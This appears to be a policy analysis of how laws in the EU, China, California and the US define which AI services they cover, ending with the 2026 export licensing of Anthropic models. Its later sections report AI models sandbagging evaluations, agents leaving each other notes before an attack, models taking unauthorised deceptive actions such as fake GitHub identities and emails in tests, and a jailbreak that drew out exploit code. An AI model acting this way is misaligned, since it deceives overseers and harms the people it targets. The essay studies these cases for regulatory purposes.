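The classification also depends heavily on web search. If OpenAI removed it, the Commission's published reason for calling ChatGPT a search engine would no longer apply, though people could still use ChatGPT for letters, spreadsheets and companionship. OpenAI is unlikely to remove a feature that 185.6 million Europeans use each month. A smaller company approaching 45 million users might be more tempted to remove search, or might move it to a separate app.

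The search engine label can also bring benefits, which reduces that temptation. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the most powerful platforms. The order expressly includes AI services with a search function, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* reported that Google challenged the order in late September and asked the court to suspend it. ChatGPT's resemblance to a search engine may therefore entitle OpenAI to Google's search data, even though it adds to the company's duties under another law. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could eventually apply the Digital Markets Act's restrictions to ChatGPT, if OpenAI meets that law's separate and stricter tests.

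### Designation is not a licence

OpenAI did not need the Commission's permission to offer ChatGPT before the designation and doesn't need it now. The company has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties. It must assess the risks of a major new function before launching it, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. OpenAI said it was preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). No court challenge by the company is known.

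Enforcement of this kind is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. But if ChatGPT is not a search engine, OpenAI will only have paid for audits the law didn't require. Under a licensing rule with the same definition, nobody would have known, during the ten months officials spent on Article 3(j), whether OpenAI could lawfully offer ChatGPT without a licence.

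## Tests of use and public effect

Some functional tests cover an AI service because of what people use it for or how it might affect the public, without comparing it to an older kind of service. Much of China's AI law takes this approach. California's law on companion chatbots and the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems also depend on use, though each defines it differently.

### China's filing duty

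China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt (Emerging Technology Observatory, translation of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). Selling access through an API does not exempt a company, because the definition of a provider includes anyone who supplies the service through a programmable interface (Library of Congress, 2023).

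Article 17 places the heaviest duty on a smaller group, the providers of services "with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" (CYRILLA translation). They must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. An earlier draft would have required an assessment from every provider that served the public, according to the Library of Congress.

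The CAC used the phrase in November 2018, before today's chatbots, in rules for forums, chat rooms, short-video apps and similar services. Operators had to assess their own security when they launched a service or expanded its functions, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The China Media Project read those rules as covering any service that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. The same phrase has since triggered filing duties for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026).

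The phrase doesn't clearly describe a chatbot, which answers one person in private, whereas people on a forum talk to each other. But a chatbot can explain a political event to millions of people in much the same words, or write the leaflets for a protest. Any general language model can do both, so on the broad reading the phrase covers every general chatbot open to the public, and the final text is hardly narrower than the draft. The tenants' website would be a borderline case in China. A letter about one boiler has no effect on public opinion, but the same tool could write letters for a whole block of tenants planning to withhold rent.

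The assessment is mostly about content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the national safety standard that supports filing, registration and testing. An earlier technical document from the same standards committee, issued in February 2024, shows how such tests can work. The assessor drew at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it was supposed to answer. A service's influence on public opinion determines only whether it has to take the test, and none of these figures measures that influence.

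### Applications built on a filed model

Companies that build on someone else's model follow a lighter procedure. If an application directly calls a model already on the national list, through an API or otherwise, its provider registers with the local cyberspace office instead of filing nationally. This rule appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on the lists, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The application must also show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's detail page. A company that retrains the model no longer simply calls it, so it would presumably need its own filing.

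The lists have grown quickly. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for August come from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
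| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations more than doubled in ten months, while national filings rose by two-thirds. ABC Color cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies. The totals also can't show how many providers did not register or file because they judged their service had no public-opinion attributes.

In practice, China's filing requirement works much like a licence. The authorities treat an unfiled service as a violation, so a provider that can't pass the assessment seems to have no safe way to serve the public. Unfiled models were among the first targets of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Shanghai's regulator directed 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove unfiled AI products and advertising for them. By June 2025, the platforms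 and AI services under its guidance had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant agents offline.

### Services that imitate a person

In April 2026 the CAC and four other Chinese agencies also issued rules for a much narrower use, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 covers services that imitate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication in order to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. This includes emotional care, companionship and support, whether provided in text, images, audio or video.

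The December 2025 draft referred only to "emotional interaction". *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a review by two lawyers, suggested that the term might need further clarification. The final text adds "sustained" but doesn't specify how many messages or days that means. Presumably, the same chatbot would fall outside the rules if it consoled a widower once, but within them if it talked to him every evening for a month.

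The exclusions in Article 2 don't clarify the scope much either. They cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where these involve no sustained emotional interaction. Since the rules apply only to sustained emotional interaction, the list just gives examples of what is probably outside them. A work assistant that someone confides in every night could still be covered. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the core definitions and the unclear position of the regulated party. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and different duties for direct and indirect providers.

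The emphasis on duration has a purpose, because messages that each comply with content rules can together amount to emotional manipulation, as the Legal Daily commentary *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) points out. Regulators then have to examine the product's design and goals. Article 10 accordingly forbids providers from making it a service's goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or lead them into dependence. Proving such a goal would be hard, but Article 8 also forbids pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

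A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial authority when it launches a human-like service, adds such a feature to an existing one, or changes the service significantly through new technology. It must do the same when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when the service may pose risks to national security or the public interest. App stores must check whether a provider has completed its assessment and filings. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

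Lawyers have read the territorial scope differently. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft's wording could cover a service offered from abroad to people in China. Latham & Watkins consider this unlikely under the final text, which, unlike the 2023 measures, doesn't mention foreign providers.

### The withdrawal of custom agents

China's largest chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, pulled AI companions before the rules took effect. Both had let users create agents, which turned a general chatbot into a named assistant, tutor, role-playing character or companion with a fixed personality (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). The most popular agents included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

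In early July Doubao told users that its agent feature would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Qwen announced that it would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Tencent's Yuanbao had taken the same step in June.

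These withdrawals went further than the rules required. A tutor with a name and a set task could have stayed outside the definition as long as nobody formed an emotional bond with it, but the companies had no easy way to tell which agents were safe. Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, which clearly falls under the rules and so takes on most of the regulatory burden. This also helps ByteDance present Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, as a general assistant. But people can still tell a general assistant that they are lonely, and it may well reply like a friend.

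The Cyberspace Administration of China has so far identified few services on the national list as offering human-like interaction. Of the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026, it identified one.

### California's companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since the start of 2026, places duties on operators of "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that people talk to in ordinary language, that give adaptive, human-like responses, and that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

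"Capable" is the broadest word in the definition, because it covers a chatbot that its operator doesn't intend as a companion and that no user treats as one. The words "including by" could introduce examples or two things that every companion chatbot must do. If they introduce requirements, a chatbot that forgets its user after each session might not qualify, because it can hardly sustain a relationship, although "multiple interactions" might mean several messages within one session. A general chatbot with a friendly tone and a memory of past conversations seems to meet the definition on either reading.

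The law has three exclusions:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- characters in video games that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to stir emotions.

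Most general chatbots can't use the first exclusion because of the word "only". Even if a company sells its chatbot as a productivity tool, productivity is not its only use if some customers talk to it for company. The exclusion for games depends on what the character can't do. For example, a studio that uses a general model to generate a tavern keeper's dialogue has to make sure that players can't draw him into a conversation about suicide. The tenants' website doesn't clearly fit any of the exclusions, but it is probably outside the law because a bot that refuses every request except for letters to landlords can't meet many social needs.

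SB 243's wide definition is workable because most of its duties are modest. Operators must publish a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. They must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They don't have to register or wait for permission. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with the California and New York laws and finds that the American ones leave the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm. China's rules aim to shape the relationship, so an error about scope has more serious consequences for a Chinese provider.

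New York's law on AI companions depends more on design. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by asking unprompted emotional questions. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A general chatbot covered in California could therefore fall outside New York's law.

### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU AI Act's category of "high-risk" AI systems is separate from its class of models with systemic risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as machinery or a medical device, or because Annex III lists its use, for example sorting job applications, grading students or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before they sell the system.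 A system with a listed use can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people.

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and sales statements, and technical documentation. A provider that advertises its chatbot as "the fastest way to rank applicants" has therefore given it a high-risk purpose, even if its terms of service exclude that use. Foreseeable misuse doesn't make a system high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk system has to plan for it.

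Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider in law and takes on all the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. If a city council adapted the tenants' website to decide who qualifies for housing support, the council would become the provider of a high-risk system. The website's original owner would have to give the council information and technical access, unless the owner had clearly said that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

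The article works less well when the system has not visibly changed. Suppose a small firm pastes fifty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and tells it to pick the best five. If the chatbot's maker has declared no particular purpose, it is unclear whether the firm has changed the purpose or only used the product. If it has changed the purpose, the firm has become the provider of a system whose weights and training data it can't inspect. If it hasn't, nobody has a provider's duties for an AI system that is choosing job candidates.

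### The argument against functional tests

All these rules run into the same difficulty with general models:

1. A functional test covers a service because of what the service is for.
2. With a general model, the user's prompt determines what the service is for, one request at a time.
3. If the test counts every use that a prompt could produce, it covers every general service.
4. If it counts only the purpose that the maker has declared, it misses any maker who declares none.

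The terms "capable" in California's rule and "social mobilization" in China's lead to the third step, and the EU's "intended purpose" leads to the fourth. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, proposed a rule with both problems. It would have applied a version of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be used in a high-risk way, unless the provider's instructions excluded all such uses. This would have covered every general chatbot, but a provider could have exempted its chatbot by adding a sentence to the manual, although the exclusion had to be made in good faith. The final Act dropped this approach and regulates general-purpose models separately.

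The second premise is somewhat too strong. Developers as well as users decide what a model does, because they train it to be warm or businesslike and to refuse some requests and encourage others. But a weaker version of the premise is enough for the argument, since even a businesslike chatbot can both sort CVs and keep someone company.

The third step is not always a defect either. A suicidal person may use any general chatbot, so a duty to have a plan for that should cover all of them. But if a rule about companionship required a licence, it would also delay tools for writing spreadsheets. Legislators who want to cover every public chatbot could say so directly, without a phrase about social needs or mobilisation that companies have to interpret.

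### Measured use

A regulator could count what people actually use a service for, rather than its possible or declared uses. Suppose a general chatbot has 300 million monthly users, 1% of whom use it mainly for companionship, while a companion app has 150,000 users, 90% of whom do. That is three million people using the chatbot mainly for companionship and 135,000 using the app that way. A rule for services used mostly for companionship would cover only the app, while a threshold of 100,000 such users would cover both. For this purpose, the number of people is therefore a better measure than the share of use.

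China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users is the right kind of test, but Article 22 doesn't specify whether a general app should count all its users or only those who use it for emotional interaction.

Counting the second group is hard because someone, or more likely a program, has to read and classify private conversations. If the program wrongly flags 2% of the other 297 million users, it adds nearly six million people to the real three million, roughly tripling the count. The provider would also choose the categories and run the program, and it has an obvious interest in a low count. User counts exist only after launch, so measured use is a better basis for imposing extra duties on large services already in operation than for licensing.

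### Interface and marketing

Officials can instead look at how a company presents its product. A name, a face, a voice, paid "relationship levels" and messages that begin "I missed you today" are good evidence that a chatbot is a companion, and officials can check for them from outside the company without reading anyone's conversations. The company also chooses most of these features before launch. EU law already treats advertising as evidence of a product's purpose.

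This works for dedicated companion apps, which have to advertise companionship to sell it. It works poorly for a general chatbot with a plain text box, because a user can form the same attachment without any of these signs. Companies can also change their advertising quickly, so a rule that depends on marketing alone would mostly lead them to describe their products as assistants.

### Configured products

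The argument is weakest where somebody has already limited the model to a specific use. An official can state the function of the tenants' website, for example, in one sentence. A rule could leave the general model alone and apply to the company that configures it for a regulated use. China's local registration of applications identifies many of these companies, and Article 25 places duties on some of them in the EU.

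Such a rule must distinguish configuring a product from using one. A user-made agent called "Anna, your caring girlfriend" is a configured product, and the company that hosts it in a public gallery is an obvious party to regulate. But a user can paste the same description into an ordinary chat and get much the same companion. The rule could reasonably exclude this private version because nobody is offering it to the public, though its effect on the user may be the same. If millions of people do this, most of the activity the rule was meant to cover will fall outside it.

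### Coverage feature by feature

A rule can also cover only part of a service. In China, a provider that adds a human-like feature to an existing service has to assess its safety, and a lawmaker could limit further duties to that feature. The EU's designation of ChatGPT may likewise apply only to web search.

It is practical to regulate a feature separately from the rest of a service when the feature can be turned off separately and has its own users and records. A gallery of custom agents meets all three conditions, so ByteDance and Alibaba could announce they were closing theirs while keeping their chatbots. Comforting a lonely user meets none of them, since it happens in the same text box as translation and arithmetic, sometimes in the same reply, and a provider can't turn it off without making the chatbot's replies cold for everyone.

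For functions like this one, a lawmaker can have a specific event trigger the duty. Article 13 of the Chinese rules requires a provider to step in when a user clearly threatens suicide, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. SB 243's crisis protocol is similar. Both apply only to services already in scope, but a legislature could require a crisis protocol from every chatbot open to the public, without anyone having to decide what each chatbot is for. Registration and licensing can't work this way, because the authority has to know which services to list before the first conversation starts.

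## Tests of measured capability

A rule meant to prevent AI-assisted hacking could cover any model that can hack, whatever the service is for. This capability test suits general-purpose models better than a test of use, because the result doesn't depend on how the provider advertises the service or what each customer types. It would also catch a small model that learned a dangerous skill from a larger one, which a compute threshold can miss. But someone has to measure the skill, and that measurement is less reliable than a count of operations.

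The main attempt so far is a US executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities.

### The executive order of June 2026

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a model meets that threshold.

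The wording leaves some doubt about what the Director determines. The phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold, but the National Law Review (2026) takes it to mean deciding whether a particular model meets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, and objects that one official would then set the standard and apply it with no outside check.

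The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The public may have to wait more than 30 days, since the release to partners comes first.

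Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it relies on no statute that would allow it. But that limit applies only to section 3, and ten days later the government used separate export-control powers against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because other developers saw what happened to Anthropic. If that is right, the definition of a covered model matters almost as much as it would under a formal licensing system.

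### What has become public since

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document. Outsiders know its contents only from unnamed sources, whose account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) differs from the order in several ways.

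| Choice | Executive order | Framework, as sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI model | A closed model, whose weights the developer doesn't publish |
| Property | Advanced cyber capabilities | State-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Cut-off | Classified | No clear definition of either term |
| Who decides | The Director of the NSA | Officials from various offices review the model |
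| When | During development, if the developer asks | As close to public release as possible |

The order's test covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that hacks poorly but could help someone design a toxin. The framework's phrase "national security risks" could cover that model. It is unclear whether the framework can widen a class of models that the order defines by cyber capability.

In September, a source told Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026) that the government's definition amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean". In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered. Later federal announcements have dealt with a separate accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed in September. Officials and signatories agreed on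 milestones on 3 December, but those listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) don't include a definition of a covered model.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, so it could cover one hosted service and leave out another that has the same hacking score and looks identical to customers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion applies to the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. A voluntary scheme would have little influence over their developers anyway. The policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

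That explanation doesn't cover American open models, whose developers might well cooperate. An early review would be especially useful for these models, since nobody can recall weights after publication. Some of their developers don't welcome the exemption either. Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

### Definitions relative to the best models

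Under a "state-of-the-art" test, whether a model is covered depends on how good other models are. Several organisations have tried to define such a class more exactly. Their definitions can be compared using s for a model's score on a set of benchmarks and B(t) for the best score any model had reached by date t.

The Center for American Progress uses the narrowest version, under which a frontier model must match or exceed today's most advanced models:

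s ≥ B(today)

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, allow a lag. They count general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best:

s ≥ B(one year ago)

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, has a similar definition, which Brundage and colleagues quote. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months:

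s > the best score among those older models

Brundage and colleagues include whole systems in their definition, so adding tools to a model could bring a service into the class even if the model's weights stayed the same. The Forum's definition covers only models, but it accepts tests of high-risk capabilities as well as conventional benchmarks, while Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks. The Forum also excludes models with a restricted release from the comparison, so a powerful model that only fifty trusted companies can use does not raise the threshold for other models.

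Brundage and colleagues wrote their definition to identify which companies need outside audits. They prefer capability to compute or spending because it is more directly connected to risk, and they focus on the newest models because people understand these least. They acknowledge that inputs such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

### A model that leaves the class without changing

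Suppose a developer releases a model called Alder on 1 January 2027. It scores 60 on a general benchmark, more than any earlier model. In a separate test, it breaks into a simulated company network in eight out of ten attempts. Other developers then release a better model every six months, each open to the public from the first day. Alder's weights and safeguards never change.

| Date | Newest model's score | Does Alder match the best? | Is Alder in the class under the 12-month definitions? | Alder's successful break-ins |
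|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 60 (Alder) | Yes | Yes | 8 in 10 |
| 1 July 2027 | 70 | No | Yes | 8 in 10 |
| 1 January 2028 | 80 | No | Yes | 8 in 10 |
| 1 July 2028 | 90 | No | No | 8 in 10 |

Under the narrowest definition, Alder leaves the class after six months. The other two definitions keep it in the class for eighteen months, until the model that scored 70 is a year old. If that model had been released only to selected partners, the Forum's definition would have kept Alder in the class for another six months. A fixed rule covering any model that succeeds in at least five attempts out of ten would cover Alder throughout.

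A relative definition suits a rule meant to study new and poorly understood models, but it is a bad way to decide when a known danger has passed. A defender of relative definitions could argue that Alder no longer adds much danger by July 2028, because attackers can use stronger models and network owners have had time to find and repair the flaws it exploits. This is a good argument if the stronger models are as easy to misuse as Alder. But if those models are covered and have strict safeguards, while Alder's host drops its own safeguards once the duties end, Alder could be the best hacking tool an ordinary criminal can get.

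The size of the class also depends on how fast models improve. If the best score rises from 60 to 80 in a year, Brundage and colleagues' definition covers every model that scores 60 or more, including one that scores 70. If the best score rises from 76 to 80, the model that scores 70 is outside the class, although it is still ten points behind the leader. Brundage and colleagues accept that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

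They also acknowledge that a specialised model can be dangerous and still score badly on general benchmarks. One remedy they suggest is to set one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, with each sufficient by itself. Alder would then leave the general class on schedule but stay in the hacking class.

### How hard the testers try

A capability score depends on both the model and how testers get it to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. Testers choose the model's instructions, tools, running time and number of attempts.

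Whether a model meets a legal capability threshold can depend on how many attempts the rule allows. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of breaking into a test network, and a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts. With one attempt, it is well below the threshold. If attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 52% in seven attempts (1 − 0.9^7) and 88% in twenty. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figures would be lower, but extra attempts could still put the model over the threshold. An attacker with an automated script may well try twenty times, unless the first failures alert the target.

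A successful break-in proves that the model can break in under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Developers who want to avoid coverage by the rules have a reason to stop testing early. Brundage and colleagues add that more capable models may become more likely to perform badly on purpose.

A rule can reduce this problem by specifying the tools, time and number of attempts, and requiring someone other than the developer to run the tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Independent testers can still miss an ability, particularly if a new technique for drawing it out appears a month after the tests.

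### Results that arrive late

A capability test always comes later than a compute estimate, and the new framework delays it further. Nolan reports that officials asked companies for models close to release rather than early versions. Testing these models gives a more accurate picture of the product customers will get, since later training can add abilities that an early version lacks. But the developer's own staff may have used the model for months before the test.

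That delay matters because a model can do harm before its release. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Nolan's summary of a conference talk, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review tied to release would probably have come too late. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, but not before it.

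A lawmaker could use compute to schedule the tests, for instance by requiring one each time a large training run passes a set number of operations. That would reveal a dangerous skill earlier, but it would also interrupt training, and some results would soon be out of date.

A hosted service can also change after release, so Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They mention stampr-AI, a project that checks APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint". A regulator could use it to detect that the host is no longer running the model that officials tested, but not to determine whether the new one is more dangerous.

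### The weights behind the safeguards

A host's safeguards can hide a model's abilities from testers. Anthropic's Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of its Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). If a host's filter blocks requests for help with hacking, an official who tests the public service may see only refusals. The developer's staff can use the model without the filter, as could anyone who stole the weights.

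In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without key cyber-safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 independent findings. They still show that a test without safeguards can reveal conduct that a test of the public service might not, and that such a test can itself cause harm.

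Whether officials should test a model with or without its safeguards depends on the duty a rule imposes. A duty to protect the weights against theft should depend on what the model can do without safeguards. If the rule decides whether the public may use the service, officials should test the service as sold, including how easily a determined user can get past its safeguards. The June order refers only to the capabilities of "AI models" and doesn't specify whether safeguards should be on. The European Commission disregards safeguards when a developer contests a model's systemic-risk status, which is the more cautious choice.

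### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Saturation is a serious problem for relative definitions. If a year-old model already has a perfect score, no new model can outperform it, and the Forum's class is empty on that test. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, however, every model with a perfect score ties with the best and stays in the class indefinitely.

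Saturation is less of a problem for a fixed threshold. If every new model can break into the test network, the test still correctly shows that all of them can. But a lawmaker who wants stricter duties for the most dangerous models needs a harder test, because this one can't show which models could break into a better-defended network.

Models can reach the top of a risk scale in the same way. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" for cyber risk in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. About seven months later it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the highest level on its scale. That level reflects the company's judgement as well as test scores, but a law that used the scale would have no higher category for Astra's successors.

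Officials can replace a saturated test, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want any legal threshold to be easy to change. But a score of 40 on the new test can't be compared with a 95 on the old one unless testers run older models on both. For a hosted model, that requires the developer to keep the old version available after customers have moved on.

### A threshold that companies can't see

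Publishing a test's threshold or a general description of the skill it measures is much less risky than publishing its questions. The questions in a hacking test could give criminals ideas, and developers could train their models to pass or fail them. An agency could announce that its rules cover any model that takes over a simulated company network in at least half of twenty attempts, without publishing the network's design. Developers could then build a similar test and estimate roughly whether their models are covered.

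Under the June order, the threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A legal analysis of the order (Mondaq, 2026) notes that this makes it harder for developers to see what would trigger federal interest. The order partly addresses this by letting them ask about a model while they are still building it. That helps a large company with regular contacts in Washington more than a small one that officials didn't invite to the August meeting. A start-up can't plan its next training run around an answer it might get only when the model is nearly finished.

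The Federation of American Scientists' independent assessors could catch mistakes in the classified process, but developers would still have no advance notice. As long as the scheme is truly voluntary, a developer that guesses wrong breaks no law. Under a licence with the same secret threshold, a developer couldn't know whether it was allowed to release its model until officials told it. A company that disagreed with their answer couldn't rely on the order in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

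## Licensing access to a named model

A government can also name the model it wants to cover instead of setting a threshold. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order on voluntary testing, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

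### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

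The licence requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide and kept its other models available.

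### The two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told publicly by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

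Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports the government's case. The company says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same weights, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. An official who learns of one hole in the safeguards can't immediately tell how large it is.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had given it only verbal evidence. As far as the company could tell, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's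 safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models on this ground would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

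Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported results were not especially dangerous, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have achieved by developing the technique further.

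The two sides also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Sacks says Anthropic refused a request to act, while the company's statement of 12 June mentions no such request and calls the order a misunderstanding. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

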